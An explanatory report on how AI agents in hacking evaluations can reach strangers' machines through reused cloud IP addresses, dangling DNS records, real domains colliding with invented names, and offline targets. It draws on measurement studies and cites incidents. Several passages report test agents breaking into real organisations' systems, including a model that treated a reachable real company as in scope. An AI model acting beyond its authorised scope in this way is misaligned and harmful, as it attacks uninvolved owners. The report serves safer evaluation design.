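# Stale IP Addresses and Dangling DNS: How Test Agents Can Reach Unintended Hosts

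## How a test points its agent at a target

AI developers, and the institutes and contractors that run tests for them, measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a computer to break into. The model works as a test agent: it issues commands through tools, reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The computer it is meant to attack is the target. Testers usually identify the target by an IP address, a domain name or an entry on a list of permitted destinations. Each of these is a pointer, which represents the machine in a configuration file. A pointer can stay unchanged for years while the machine behind it disappears and somebody else's takes its place, a process called infrastructure drift in this report. An agent that follows the old pointer reaches an unintended host, a machine outside the test whose owner usually doesn't know the test exists.

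Test agents have already reached strangers' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into the systems of three organisations during security exercises, and Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes agents that probed its own site in October 2026. The three break-ins began with invented names or an unreachable target rather than a recycled address, but they resemble stale-address failures because the testers were wrong about what their agent could reach.

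### Addresses, names and leases

An IP address is the number that a network uses to deliver traffic to a machine. In IPv4, the older and still common format, it consists of four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 203.0.113.25. Addresses that begin with 10 or 192.168, and those from 172.16 to 172.31, are private, which means they work only inside a local network and many organisations use the same ones. A public address is unique across the internet. A tester's stray connection to a private address therefore normally stays inside the tester's own network, while one to a public address can reach anyone's machine.

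People and configuration files often use domain names in place of addresses, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates those names into addresses. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues, 2020) describes how a lookup works. When a program looks up a name, a local resolver first searches its cache of recent answers. If the answer isn't there, the resolver queries a DNS server. If that server has no answer either, it starts at the root of the system and works down the hierarchy to the authoritative server, which holds the domain owner's own records.

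The two most important kinds of record here are the A record, which gives an IPv4 address, and the CNAME record, which gives another name for the resolver to look up. In an example from Squarcina and colleagues, the CNAME record for www.shop.fox.com gives a name at the shop-hosting company Shopify, and the record for that name gives an address. Fox controls the first record and Shopify the second. Each record also carries a time to live, the number of seconds for which a cache may keep it (300 for the Fox record, 3,600 for the Shopify one). The resolver then fetches the record again, which keeps the cache consistent with the authoritative server, but DNS does not check whether the address in a record still belongs to whoever wrote the record.

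A public IP address often doesn't stay with the same cloud customer, because cloud customers borrow their addresses. A team that needs a public machine usually rents one from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the address comes with it. When the machine stops using an ordinary public address, AWS returns the address to a shared pool and the customer cannot get it back. Customers who need a fixed address can use an Elastic IP address, which AWS allocates to an account rather than a machine. According to AWS's *Elastic IP addresses*, it is "yours until you release it", and the customer can put it in a DNS record.

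A fixed address stays with the account after the machine is deleted, and AWS warns that it keeps charging for the address until someone releases it manually. The address then returns to the provider's pool. According to AWS's *Release an Elastic IP address*, the old holder cannot recover it once another account has it. AWS's *ReleaseAddress* tells customers to update their DNS records and any servers or devices that communicate with the address. Customers have to do this themselves because the provider cannot see every configuration file that contains the address.

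### The harness, the exercise and its scope

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation harness as the infrastructure that runs evaluations from end to end. It gives the model instructions and tools, runs many tasks at once, records the steps, grades the results and adds them up. It is different from an agent harness, which lets a model act by passing along its tool calls and returning the results. One attempt at a task is a trial, and the full record of a trial is its transcript.

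Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a harness that sits outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run, and sends those commands in. A configuration file lists the machines to build. One example in UK AISI's *Sandboxing* has a machine for the agent and a second one called "victim", and Inspect creates a separate set for every attempt. The pointer to the target is unlikely to go stale in this design, because the two are created and deleted together. Stale pointers are mainly a risk for targets defined outside the file, such as a cloud machine that several teams share or a practice network that a contractor maintains.

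Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks. As Anthropic describes the format, the model receives a fictional scenario and learns that secret information, the "flag", is hidden on another machine on the network. It has to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it can find. Testers deliberately leave the method open to see what the model comes up with, so the agent's limits have to come from the scope, which is the set of systems that the testers authorise it to touch.

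Testers can define the scope in the prompt, the network rules and the target list, but the prompt is the only one the agent is sure to read. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that every prompt state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and that it phrase the boundaries as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the agent turns out to have access, which would make the statement "you do not have internet access" false. The prompts in Anthropic's own incidents included that statement but not the instruction. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that none of them stated which systems were in scope.

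Network rules restrict the agent regardless of what it has read. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the harness documentation from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, describes a sandbox that blocks nearly all egress (traffic leaving the test environment) by default. The tester then adds the destinations the exercise needs to an allowlist, which permits traffic to them. One example allows the name target.example.com and a private range of 256 addresses. Testers can easily lose such defaults. Inspect's automatically generated configuration allows no network access, but UK AISI warns that a custom file replaces it completely. Docker Compose, the tool that reads the file, permits outbound internet traffic unless the file forbids it.

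The target list is the harness's record of what to attack, and in a typical setup the prompt and the allowlist both take their names and addresses from it. But the copies stop matching over time, and one can cover much more than another. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the security company that built the exercises in Anthropic's report, says that the instructions in one exercise gave the target's name and its correct internal addresses. The network also let traffic out to the internet, where a real domain had the same name, and in a handful of runs the agent went to that domain.

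### Pointer, machine and owner

A target involves a pointer, a machine that answers at that pointer, and a party that owns the machine. Any of these can change while the other two stay the same. If the testers rebuild a crashed target at its old address, the new machine has the same owner, so the change may spoil a measurement but harms nobody. If a contractor that agreed to a test sells the server to a client, the machine and its address stay the same, but the contractor's permission no longer applies because the client now owns the server. A test is safe only while the pointer leads to the intended machine and that machine still belongs to someone who agreed to the test.

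Routine checks look at much less than this. Kubernetes, a common system for running software in containers, has built-in health checks, and *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes what counts as a pass. The web check passes on any status code from 200 to 399. The connection check passes if the port is open, even if the other side closes the connection immediately. These checks are sensible for containers that Kubernetes started itself, because there is no doubt about whose they are. But a harness that relies on checks like these establishes only that something is running at the address. There seems to be no published survey of what evaluation harnesses check before a run, so we can't say that most of them check no more than this.

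Agents can also infer that a host belongs to the test because it responds. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company. Anthropic reports that the model assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable and the name matched.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a testing firm builds a practice target in the cloud and records its fixed address, 203.0.113.25, in the target list, the allowlist and the prompt. The address belongs to no real machine because internet standards reserve its block for examples.

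| Date in 2026 | Event | What answers at the address | Who holds the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The testers rent a machine and a fixed address and build the target | The practice target | The testing firm |
| 29 May | The project ends and an engineer deletes the machine | Nothing | The testing firm |
| 12 June | A colleague trimming the cloud bill releases the address | Nothing | The cloud provider |
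| 20 July | The provider allocates the address to a company that books dental appointments | The company's patient portal | The booking company |
| 14 September | A second team reruns the March test on a new model | The company's patient portal | The booking company |

On 14 September every check passes. The harness reads the target list and finds a well-formed address. The firewall lets the traffic through because the address has been on its allowlist since March. The health check requests the front page and gets a 200 status. The agent's prompt describes a deliberately vulnerable web application running at 203.0.113.25. The agent finds a web application at that address and begins to attack it.

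The earlier steps produced no errors either. The release in June succeeded because the account held the address, and the allocation in July was routine for the provider. The colleague who released the address had no reason to know about a file in another team's repository. The result also looks normal, because the portal contains no flag and the grader records a failed attempt, just as it would if the model weren't good enough. The only visible trace may be a burst of odd requests in the booking company's logs, which people there may not read.

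The health check passed because a new tenant's machine was answering at the address by the time the second team reran the test. Had they rerun it in early July, when nothing answered there, the check would have failed and somebody would probably have gone looking for the missing machine.

### Four routes to an unintended host

The booking company had a stale IP address, one that remained in use in a configuration file after its former holder had given it up. In this route, the address itself is reassigned, so a correctly typed address leads to a different customer's machine.

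A domain name can also keep pointing to a resource after the resource is released. If the testing firm's target list had included a domain name whose DNS record pointed to 203.0.113.25, releasing the address would have left a dangling DNS record. Squarcina and colleagues give two common reasons why such records persist: the person who releases the resource doesn't tell the person who manages the domain, or the resource expires automatically and nobody notices. A dangling record is harder to spot than a stale IP address because the testers still own the domain, so a check of domain ownership would pass. But whoever now controls the released resource decides what the name serves, and if an outsider gains that control, the result is a subdomain takeover.

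Sometimes the domain name in a test never belonged to the tester. Scenario writers invent companies and give them domain names, and a plausible name may already belong to someone. Irregular normally checks its invented names against existing companies and websites, but in one case its initial review missed a little-known real domain. No lease had lapsed and no record was out of date in that case. Drift can cause the same collision if someone registers a name after it has been checked, so Irregular now wants to revalidate names before each run.

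On the last route, the target goes offline or never started properly, and the agent looks elsewhere without any misleading pointer. Anthropic says that agents will often look for other ways to complete a challenge when the target is offline or the task is impossible, and it asks its testing partners to confirm beforehand that each challenge has a solution. An accurate target list gives little protection because the agent is now choosing its own destinations. The remaining restraints are the network rule, if there is one, and the agent's own judgement. A simple health check helps on this route alone, and only if the target is already down when the check runs. It can't catch a target that crashes later in the run, and the runs in the incidents that Anthropic assessed lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

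## Cloud addresses that pass to a new customer

The booking company in the invented example got the testing firm's old address through an ordinary request to its cloud provider, which chose the address. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so providers rent the same ones to one customer after another. Several groups of researchers have rented such addresses and recorded traffic meant for earlier customers.

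### From one customer to the next

A cloud provider usually gives a machine a private address and translates traffic between that address and a public one, as Pauley, Domico and colleagues (2022) explain in *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale*. To move the public address to another customer, the provider only has to change the translation, and the change takes effect at once.

When a customer asks for an address, the provider can assign any free one. AWS chooses at random from its pool but leaves each address unused for at least 30 minutes after its release. Earlier studies cited by Pauley and colleagues found that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud also seem to choose at random. Some customers keep an address for a long time, but those who use autoscaling, which rents extra machines when demand rises and gives them up when it falls, may hold one for less than a day.

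In *My Catch Of 4 Months In The Amazon IP Address Space*, Verhoef (2017) describes telling Amazon in October 2016 that his rented machines were receiving other customers' traffic. AWS replied that it would add a "cooldown", a waiting period to make an address less likely to pass to another customer while traffic for it was still in transit. It released the feature in February 2017. A thirty-minute cooldown is long enough for connections already under way but too short for some DNS caches. A record with a time to live of 3,600 seconds, like the Shopify one in the earlier example, can send visitors to the old address for up to an hour. The cooldown also doesn't help when someone reuses a target list three months later.

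Since August 2017, AWS has let customers recover Elastic IP addresses (EIPs) they have released, if no other customer has taken them. According to AWS's *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) now allows customers to recover accidentally released EIPs* (2017), customers who try sooner are more likely to succeed. AWS does not guarantee a minimum recovery period.

### Settings that outlast the address

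In *Securing Cloud Services against Squatting Attacks*, Pauley calls a configuration "latent" when it no longer serves its purpose but still refers to an old address. It could be a DNS record, a server's saved connection, or an address written into a mobile app or on a sticky note. Automatic services are a common source because they keep sending without anyone's attention. Amazon's Simple Notification Service (SNS), for example, keeps delivering messages to a subscribed address, and charging the customer for them, after the subscriber has given up the address.

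Route 53, Amazon's DNS service, runs health checks that test whether a customer's machine is up, and some of these also reached Verhoef's machines. So did automatic notifications from the payment company Stripe and the code-hosting company GitHub, which send updates to whatever address a customer has registered.

Firewall rules can also still list an old address. AWS notes that customers put Elastic IP addresses on allowlists because those addresses don't change. If a customer releases one, a rule that admits traffic from that address will admit traffic from its next holder. Pauley and colleagues discuss this risk but say that nobody had observed such an attack. Rules for outgoing traffic, like the one in the invented example, matter more for a test harness.

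The Penn State researchers who ran the largest study of such leftover settings also interviewed affected customers. Penn State's *Cloud server leasing can leave sensitive data up for grabs* (2022) reports that many organisations had little idea how their dozens or hundreds of cloud accounts were being used or shut down. Eric Pauley, who led the study, told IT Brew that separate units were deploying cloud services without following best practice, and that managers above them struggled to keep track (*Cloud squatters find data meant for previous tenants*, 2022).

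Pauley and colleagues use a simple model of how long leftover settings last. If a customer held an address for *d* days and left a setting behind, the setting survives for at least another *t* days with probability e^(−t/d). Under this model, settings for long-held addresses last longer. Their reasoning is that people often configure long-lived machines by hand and rarely update them, while software manages the short-lived ones. In the invented example, the testing firm held its address for 101 days and the second team used it 94 days after the release. Under the model, a leftover setting has a 39% chance of lasting that long.

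That figure is illustrative. Three years of web requests to rented AWS addresses fit an exponential curve, which supports the general shape. But the researchers couldn't see how long earlier customers had held those addresses, so the link between *d* and the life of the setting is still an assumption. A target list in an archived repository may also last far longer than a subscription that appears on a monthly bill.

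### What arrives at a reused address

In a small experiment, Verhoef rented cheap servers in several AWS regions, kept each for about ten minutes and logged the web requests that came in. Over four months he collected about 80,000 requests, including many SNS messages with personal information. He also received requests for Google, Netflix and other large sites. These seemed to have come through a proxy, a machine that forwards other people's traffic, but he couldn't explain all of them. He acknowledged that some requests might be forged. The total is therefore a loose upper limit on the number of requests meant for earlier customers.

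The Penn State team used the same approach on a much larger scale in *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022). Starting in March 2021, they rented more than 3 million servers over 101 days in us-east-1, an AWS region that serves the US East Coast. They again kept each server for ten minutes and recorded whatever traffic arrived, without requesting any data. AWS assigns each server a random address from its pool, and the team received 1.5 million different addresses, or 56% of those available.

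These addresses received more than 5 million messages from the cloud services SNS, Route 53, CloudFront (content delivery) and API Gateway (which passes requests to customers' applications). SNS sent by far the most sensitive material. Pauley reports that one social services organisation was sending the real-time locations and personal details of its employees and clients to an address it no longer held.

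The researchers also identified seven classes of third-party service that were still using old addresses. These involved dozens of exploitable software systems, including databases, caches and mobile apps, across hundreds of servers. Some apps were still sending analytics data to companies that had stopped collecting it. The team also found 5,446 domain names that pointed to addresses it had received, which is a dangling DNS problem.

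These numbers show that leftover settings are common, but they don't give the share of released addresses that have one. A single forgotten subscription can send thousands of messages, so 5 million messages could come from far fewer customers. The study covered only one region of one provider in 2021, and its sample left out addresses that customers kept throughout. Pauley and colleagues later put the region's total at 16 million addresses, about ten times as many as the team received.

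Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) later studied more providers but far fewer addresses in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*. They kept 336 addresses at AWS, Google Cloud, Azure, Vultr and DigitalOcean from 5 to 23 April 2025 and never replied to incoming traffic. Because they kept the same addresses throughout, they could check whether traffic for earlier customers, which they call "traffic spillover", declined over time. Average traffic per address fell by roughly a fifth, as one would expect if old senders were gradually stopping.

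However, the overall decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because a weighted average suggests that about two-thirds of it came from Vultr, which supplied only 30 of the 336 addresses. Vultr's addresses had by far the steepest fall, and Kempen and colleagues trace it mainly to one network whose bursts of traffic stopped late in the period. The fall in AWS's addresses is better evidence, since it was smaller but still statistically significant.

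Leftover traffic may also be very uneven. Kempen, Schumann and Holz (2026), in *Split Skies*, ran 28 machines at Tencent Cloud and DigitalOcean in May and June 2025. They excluded two traffic streams, each aimed at one port on one machine, because the volume would have distorted the rest of the results. They labelled the streams as spillover only because they resembled the spillover in the earlier study.

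### Old customers' traffic and ordinary scanning

Every public cloud address receives unsolicited traffic, whoever held it before, some from researchers mapping the internet and some from people looking for machines to break into. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, in *DSCOPE*, found up to 450 times as much traffic aimed specifically at cloud addresses as they would expect if scanners chose targets at random. An unexpected request at a rented address is therefore weak evidence that an earlier customer's system sent it.

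Web requests from Amazon's services include the service's name, so the counts of cloud messages are fairly reliable, apart from possible forgeries. Database login attempts are harder to classify because they could come from a forgotten client or from an intruder trying every address in the range.

An address's history also affects how much scanning it receives. *Cloud Watching* (2023) studied decoy servers at five cloud providers in 23 countries. Addresses that had once hosted services listed by Shodan or Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines, received seven times more exploits than addresses with no such history. The new customer receives this traffic even if the old one cleaned up every setting. *DSCOPE* found that addresses AWS had acquired recently drew 21% fewer scanners than its older ones, which suggests that many scanners rely on outdated lists of cloud addresses.

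### A test agent as one of the senders

In all these studies, the researchers held the reassigned addresses and observed traffic meant for the previous holders. A harness with an old target list would send the same kind of traffic. This is an inference, since none of the studies reports traffic from an AI evaluation and the largest dates from 2021. But any system can cause the problem if it stores an address and connects to it without checking who holds it now, and a harness can easily do this.

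Verhoef noticed that Route 53's health checks were still testing addresses that customers had given up. If the new holder's server returned a normal status code, Route 53 could count it as one of the old customer's working machines. The harness in the invented example makes the same mistake when its health check accepts the booking company's portal as the target.

A forgotten subscription that sends messages to a stranger leaks the sender's own data, whereas a test agent that follows a stale address harms the address's new holder. The agent also adapts to the replies it receives, while a notification service keeps sending regardless.

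The measurement studies would probably have missed such an agent. A service that sends a message every minute will show up during a ten-minute rental, but a test that runs for one day every three months would be active during only about one in 90 such rentals. Even then, the agent's first probes would look like ordinary scanning. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence about how often this happens.

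The fuller the pool of addresses, the more often an old address leads to another customer's machine. In many of their simulations, Pauley and colleagues assume that customers hold 90% of the addresses at the busiest time. If a real pool stayed that full, an address released long ago would belong to another customer about nine times in ten. The agent would reach a working service less often than that, because many of those customers' firewalls would block the connection.

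The new holder is also likely to be an ordinary customer. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) identified 20,904 cases in which attackers had taken over released cloud resources through old DNS records. None involved an IP address, apparently because random allocation makes a particular address expensive to obtain. The study looked for malicious content on websites, so it couldn't detect someone quietly reading incoming traffic. Still, the result suggests that whoever now holds a test's old address probably got it by chance and doesn't know it might be attacked.

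### Safer ways to choose the next holder

Providers could choose more carefully who gets an address next. Pauley and colleagues used a simulator to compare four policies for assigning addresses, in work first posted in 2022 and published at a security conference in 2025. They assumed that customers leave a setting behind after one in ten releases of an address. A simulated attacker then rented addresses for ten minutes at a time to look for these settings, with no limit on the number of accounts.

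| Policy | Which free address the customer gets | Reduction in leftover settings the attacker finds, compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any that has been free for 30 minutes | None (the baseline) |
| Least recently used | The one that has been free longest | Slight |
| Tagging | One the same customer held before, or else the one free longest | 46.0% |
| Scan segmentation | One the same customer held before, or else one whose past use resembles the customer's own | 83.8% |

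An attacker who wants to see many addresses can't afford to keep each one for long, and segmentation relies on this. When a customer releases an address, the policy protects it for a period proportional to how long the customer held it, and the remaining protection falls each day. A customer who needs a new address gets the one whose remaining protection is closest to that customer's average holding time. Short-term renters therefore mostly receive addresses that other short-term renters have just released, or ones that have been free for a long time. Opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker much, because a new account starts with an average holding time of zero.

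This is a good defence against people who collect addresses, but it may work less well for stale test targets. An address that a testing firm held for months would tend to go to another customer who keeps addresses for months, and such a customer is more likely to be running a real service. Segmentation might therefore make the agent more likely to find something to attack, though this is speculative because the researchers didn't simulate misdirected tests. Tagging would help more directly whenever it returns the address to the testing firm, since the old pointer would then lead to the firm's own account.

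In simulations without an attacker, tagging and segmentation both passed on fewer leftover settings than random choice, and tagging did slightly better than segmentation. Neither lengthened the shortest wait before an address was reused, which could be as little as 30 minutes. Only the least-recently-used policy reliably kept addresses out of use for longer, and its advantage shrank as the pool filled. Once customers held more than 97% of the addresses, no policy could consistently maintain even the 30-minute wait.

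Segmentation adds little overhead because AWS already records who last held each address, and the policy needs only one extra timestamp. It mainly disadvantages honest new customers, whose accounts look the same as an attacker's new ones. They may receive addresses that spammers used and that other sites now block. Longer waiting periods cost the provider money because idle addresses earn nothing. Providers may also hesitate to take responsibility for mistakes in their customers' settings. No major provider had deployed the new policies when the researchers published them.

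### Addresses that don't go back to the pool

Amazon responded to the 2022 study mostly by helping customers find their own mistakes. The measures, which Pauley lists and AWS confirmed in August 2021, included warnings for customers who subscribe an Elastic IP address directly to SNS, scans for outdated subscriptions and health checks, and rules that customers can apply across their accounts. They don't cover a target list in a testing firm's repository, because AWS can't see it.

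Customers can instead keep the address from passing to someone else. A testing firm could hold its Elastic IP addresses for the whole test campaign, and AWS explains how to use access policies to block accidental releases. If the agent and target are on the same cloud network, the firm could also use private addresses. Another option is IPv6, which has so many addresses that providers don't need to reuse them.

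Large organisations can also use "bring your own IP", which lets them use addresses they already own inside the provider's cloud. When they delete a machine, its address stays in their range and the provider never gives it to anyone else. A stale entry in the target list then leads either to nothing or to another of the organisation's own machines, where a test could still do damage if the machine runs something important.

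This works only if the organisation owns the range. *Sublet Your Subnet* (Du, Fontugne and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 4.1% of the IPv4 address blocks advertised on the internet in April 2024 were leased. When a testing firm's lease on a block ends, every address from that block in its old target lists can pass to the next tenant on the same day.

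## DNS records that outlive the systems they name

A testing firm can put domain names in its target list instead of IP addresses. If it rebuilds a machine at a new address, an engineer changes one DNS record and every copy of the list still works. But if the firm deletes the machine and forgets to remove the DNS record, the name will still point to the old address, even after someone else rents it.

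### How a record comes to dangle

Liu, Hao and Wang (2016), in *All Your DNS Records Point to Us*, compare a dangling DNS record to a dangling pointer in a program, which refers to memory the program has already freed. They call a dangling record unsafe if an outsider could get hold of the resource it points to. Many dangling records are harmless. For example, a university that owns its address range may leave a record pointing to an unused address in that range, which outsiders can't easily obtain. The same mistake with an address from a cloud provider's shared pool is unsafe.

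Liu and his co-authors traced some of the records they found to their causes. MediaFire, a file-hosting company, had moved its help pages to its main site and released the cloud machine behind support.mediafire.com, but nobody deleted the record. The domain of GeoIQ, a location-analysis company acquired in 2012, still pointed to a cloud address that its owners had released, apparently around August 2015. More than half of the main domains with this problem belonged to startups that had closed, rebranded or been acquired. In every case the researchers checked, the owners had released the machine but kept renewing the domain. A renewed domain is therefore poor evidence that anyone maintains its records. The records for a contractor's practice targets could easily remain in the same way after the contract ends and the machines are released.

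Several types of record can dangle, with different consequences.

| Record | What it gives | How it comes to dangle | What the new holder controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address (A) | An IPv4 address | The owner releases the address | Whatever the name serves |
| Alias (CNAME) | Another name to look up | The other name expires, or its owner closes the hosting account behind it | Whatever the alias serves |
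| Mail (MX) | The servers that accept a domain's email | The owner leaves the mail service, or a server's domain expires | Some or all of the incoming email |
| Name server (NS) | The servers that answer lookups for a domain | A server's domain expires, or its owner releases its address | The answers that server gives for names in the domain |

Name-server records are the most dangerous because they affect a whole domain. They also seem to dangle least often. Liu and colleagues found only four cases. However, a domain usually lists several name servers, and Borgolte, Fiebig and colleagues (2018) point out in *Cloud Strife* that if one stops responding, the visitor's software tries another, so people may notice only a slight delay. The addresses of name servers are also stored in their own entries, called glue records. *Rethinking the Security Threats of Stale DNS Glue Records* (2024) found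 that 23.18% of glue records were outdated across 1,096 top-level domains (endings such as .com), though this doesn't mean an outsider could take over all of those servers.

Any of these records can also be a wildcard. A wildcard for *.example.com supplies an answer for every name under example.com that has no record of its own, so a misspelt target name, or one that nobody ever set up, will still resolve.

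Wildcards can be unsafe even while the site they were made for is running. Squarcina and colleagues found hosting companies that let one customer claim a subdomain of a domain another customer had already connected. Of the 21 services whose ownership checks they could test, 17 had some weakness of this kind.

### Several records, several owners

A DNS lookup often passes through several records, and a mistake at any step can send visitors to the wrong place. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the shopping site OpenSky had an alias from www2.opensky.com to blog.opensky.com, which was itself an alias for a WordPress address. OpenSky had registered only the blog name with WordPress, so the blog worked, but visitors to the www2 name got an error page. Another WordPress customer could have claimed the www2 name.

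The error came from the way large hosting companies put many customers' sites behind one address. The server uses the name in the visitor's request to select the site. When a customer leaves, the server still answers at that address. The only way to find out whether a particular site is there is to request it by name.

Reading the records doesn't always reveal the problem either. Some subdomains in the study were aliases for domains that had expired, and 39% of those expired domains closely resembled the subdomain. For example, the University of California, Berkeley had an alias from rps.berkeley.edu to rpsberkeley.org. An engineer reviewing a target list would probably see nothing wrong with that entry. Another 21% of the expired domains had belonged to outside services that had shut down, and 7% were typos.

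DNSSEC doesn't prevent dangling records from being accepted. It uses digital signatures to let a resolver confirm that a record came from the domain's owner and that nobody altered it on the way. A dangling record passes this check because the owner did publish it.

### Corrections take time to arrive

Because resolvers cache old answers, a corrected record doesn't reach everyone at once. The old record for support.mediafire.com had a time to live of 86,400 seconds, so resolvers could cache it for up to a day. When Liu and colleagues studied AWS, it had not yet introduced its cooldown, and a released address could go to another customer immediately.

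Borgolte and colleagues add that some resolvers keep answers for longer than the record allows, in breach of the DNS standard. Even if an owner updates the record before releasing the old address, visitors with a cached answer will still go to that address for a while. The researchers advise cloud customers to keep the old address until the caches have cleared, preferably for a day to a week.

The testers and the agent may use different resolvers. An engineer who corrects a record and checks it from a laptop could see the new address while the sandbox's resolver still returns the old one to the agent.

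### How many names are open to takeover

Liu and colleagues made the first large count of dangling DNS records. They examined main domains from seven years of top-million website lists, along with about 570,000 subdomains of popular, university and government sites. They counted a record pointing to a cloud address as confirmed only if the provider had assigned them that address during the study.

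Researchers confirmed 791 unsafe DNS records, of which 467 affected 277 of the 10,000 most popular domains and 52 university domains. Another 5,982 records were potentially unsafe because they pointed to cloud addresses that didn't respond in two scans a month apart. Over 90% of the unsafe records had been that way for more than a year. Most owners of the affected subdomains acknowledged the researchers' warning, but only two-thirds of those owners acted on it.

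Borgolte and colleagues arrived at a far larger number, classing 702,180 domain names as pointing to a free address at some time during 60 days of tests. These made up 0.539% of the 130,274,722 names they had collected from records of real DNS traffic, all of which pointed to AWS, Microsoft Azure or DigitalOcean in the spring and summer of 2017. They tested the address behind each name about every six hours.

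This is the source of the often-quoted figure of over 700,000 vulnerable domains, which the researchers call an upper bound because a strict firewall can make a working machine look like an empty address. Most of the cases were temporary. In 80.31%, the owner was still using the name and had released the old address before updating the record. Only 17.24% were abandoned. In the remaining 2.45%, the name had both a working address and an old one, so some visitors could reach the wrong machine while the site seemed healthy.

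The abandoned names are probably the closest match for test targets, since a finished evaluation has no new machine to move to. If the 17.24% applies evenly to names, it comes to about 121,000 of the 130 million.

The next large study, by Squarcina and colleagues, covered about 26 million subdomains of the 50,000 most popular sites. They found 1,520 names on 887 sites that an outsider could take over. Discontinued hosting services accounted for 83% of these and expired domains for the rest. They separately list another 187,498 names on 13,532 sites as "potentially vulnerable" because these pointed to cloud machines that seemed to be gone but might not have been.

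Organisations with many names had more trouble keeping track of them. About 15% of the sites with over 50,000 subdomains had at least one open to takeover. The rate was 7.32% among .edu domains and 1.81% among .com domains. By this measure, an AI developer or contractor that creates new names for every exercise is increasing its risk of a takeover.

All three studies were slow to repeat, which made it hard to see how quickly new cases appeared. *Detecting and Measuring Security Risks of Hosting-Based Dangling Domains* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with a system called HostingChecker. It reconstructs chains of records from 101 billion past DNS answers, so it doesn't have to look up every name again. HostingChecker completed 101 rounds between December 2021 and July 2022, each taking about a day.

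HostingChecker found 10,351 subdomains open to takeover through 65 vulnerable hosting services. Zhang and colleagues describe this as more than eight times the previous total, but they searched the top million sites rather than the top 50,000 and knew of more vulnerable services, so the higher count is weak evidence that the problem had grown.

An average of 270 new cases appeared each week, or about 8,600 over the study, so fewer than 2,000 names may have been open when it began. Many owners fixed the problem quickly, but 36.3% of the names stayed open for over a month. Clients continued to look up 45.5% of the names, from 70 million addresses in total. Forgotten configurations could account for some of those lookups, though the DNS data can't show why anyone looked up a name.

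### What an outsider gains with a subdomain

Whoever controls a subdomain can sometimes affect the rest of the domain, because browsers treat names under the same registered domain as related. For example, a website can store a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser, often to keep a user logged in, and share it with all the site's subdomains.

Squarcina and colleagues studied sites with a vulnerable subdomain and collected 24,924 cookies that seemed to manage logins. Someone who took over the subdomain could have read 14% of these cookies and interfered with 99%. On 53 sites, loose rules about sharing data between web pages would also have let that person read information from other parts of the site. These figures are approximate because the researchers didn't log in to the sites and used a rule of thumb to pick out the login cookies.

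A firm that puts disposable practice targets under its main company domain also takes on this risk. If one of those names lapses and someone takes it over, the firm's staff and customers may be exposed, even if no test uses the name again. A separate domain for tests would limit the damage.

### Criminals do take over abandoned names

Until 2024, researchers had mostly counted dangling DNS records that attackers could hijack. Frieß and colleagues then identified 20,904 hijacks, the first large body of evidence that criminals were exploiting these records. The team began monitoring about 1.5 million cloud-hosted names in January 2020 and had 3.1 million by the end of the three-year study. They downloaded each site's front page and list of pages every week, then looked for the same suspicious changes on sites with unrelated owners.

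The researchers found abuse on 17,698 names, about 0.6% of those they were monitoring by the end. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500. A third of the hijacks lasted more than 65 days. The number of simultaneous hijacks rose from late 2021 into 2023, although some of that rise may reflect the growing list of monitored names.

Every hijack the team found involved a service where customers choose the name of their own resource. Microsoft Azure hosted more than half of the hijacked content. Abandoned storage was another common source, with 2,227 hijacks using released names at Amazon's S3 service, which stores files and can serve them as a website. The team found no hijacks at Google Cloud, which gives resources random names. They recommend that other providers do the same, or stop customers from reusing recently released names.

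The hijackers used about 75% of the pages the team collected to try to manipulate search rankings, often to promote Indonesian gambling sites. The team found hardly any malware, but did find 83 stolen login cookies for sale that matched three of the hijacked names. Its method works best on campaigns that put similar pages on many sites, so it could have missed a hijacker who copied the original site and changed little.

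A released IP address usually reaches its next holder by chance, but a DNS alias to a name that the testers chose at a hosting company is more likely to lead to someone who claimed that name on purpose.

### Why the counts differ so much

The totals in this research run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, partly because the teams counted different things. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN*. They studied 45 content delivery networks, companies that serve copies of websites from machines around the world, and found that 39 didn't check whether a customer owned a domain before accepting it. They counted 332,710 names as exposed to abuse, but only 1,449 of them as dangling. Nearly all the others were exposed to abuse that doesn't change where an ordinary visitor ends up, so the smaller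 number is the relevant one for a misdirected test.

The method of checking also matters. Frieß and colleagues compared three ways of testing whether a site is up, using hijacked names hosted in the cloud:

- 72% answered a ping, a basic request for any response from a machine.
- 93% accepted a connection on one of the usual web ports.
- 89% responded when the researchers requested the site by name.

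A study that relied on pings alone would count many working sites as abandoned. Connection tests can produce the opposite error, because a shared server accepts connections for customers who have already left. Borgolte and colleagues reduced the first error by combining pings with tests of 36 common ports, but a strict firewall could still make a working site look abandoned.

Scans for unresponsive machines also miss the case that matters most for a test, in which a released address has a new tenant whose machine responds. The address no longer looks free, so the scan doesn't count it, even though the old record now points the name to a stranger's machine. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they similarly couldn't tell how many of the names they studied had already been taken over. A harness that only checks whether its target responds can't detect a new tenant either.

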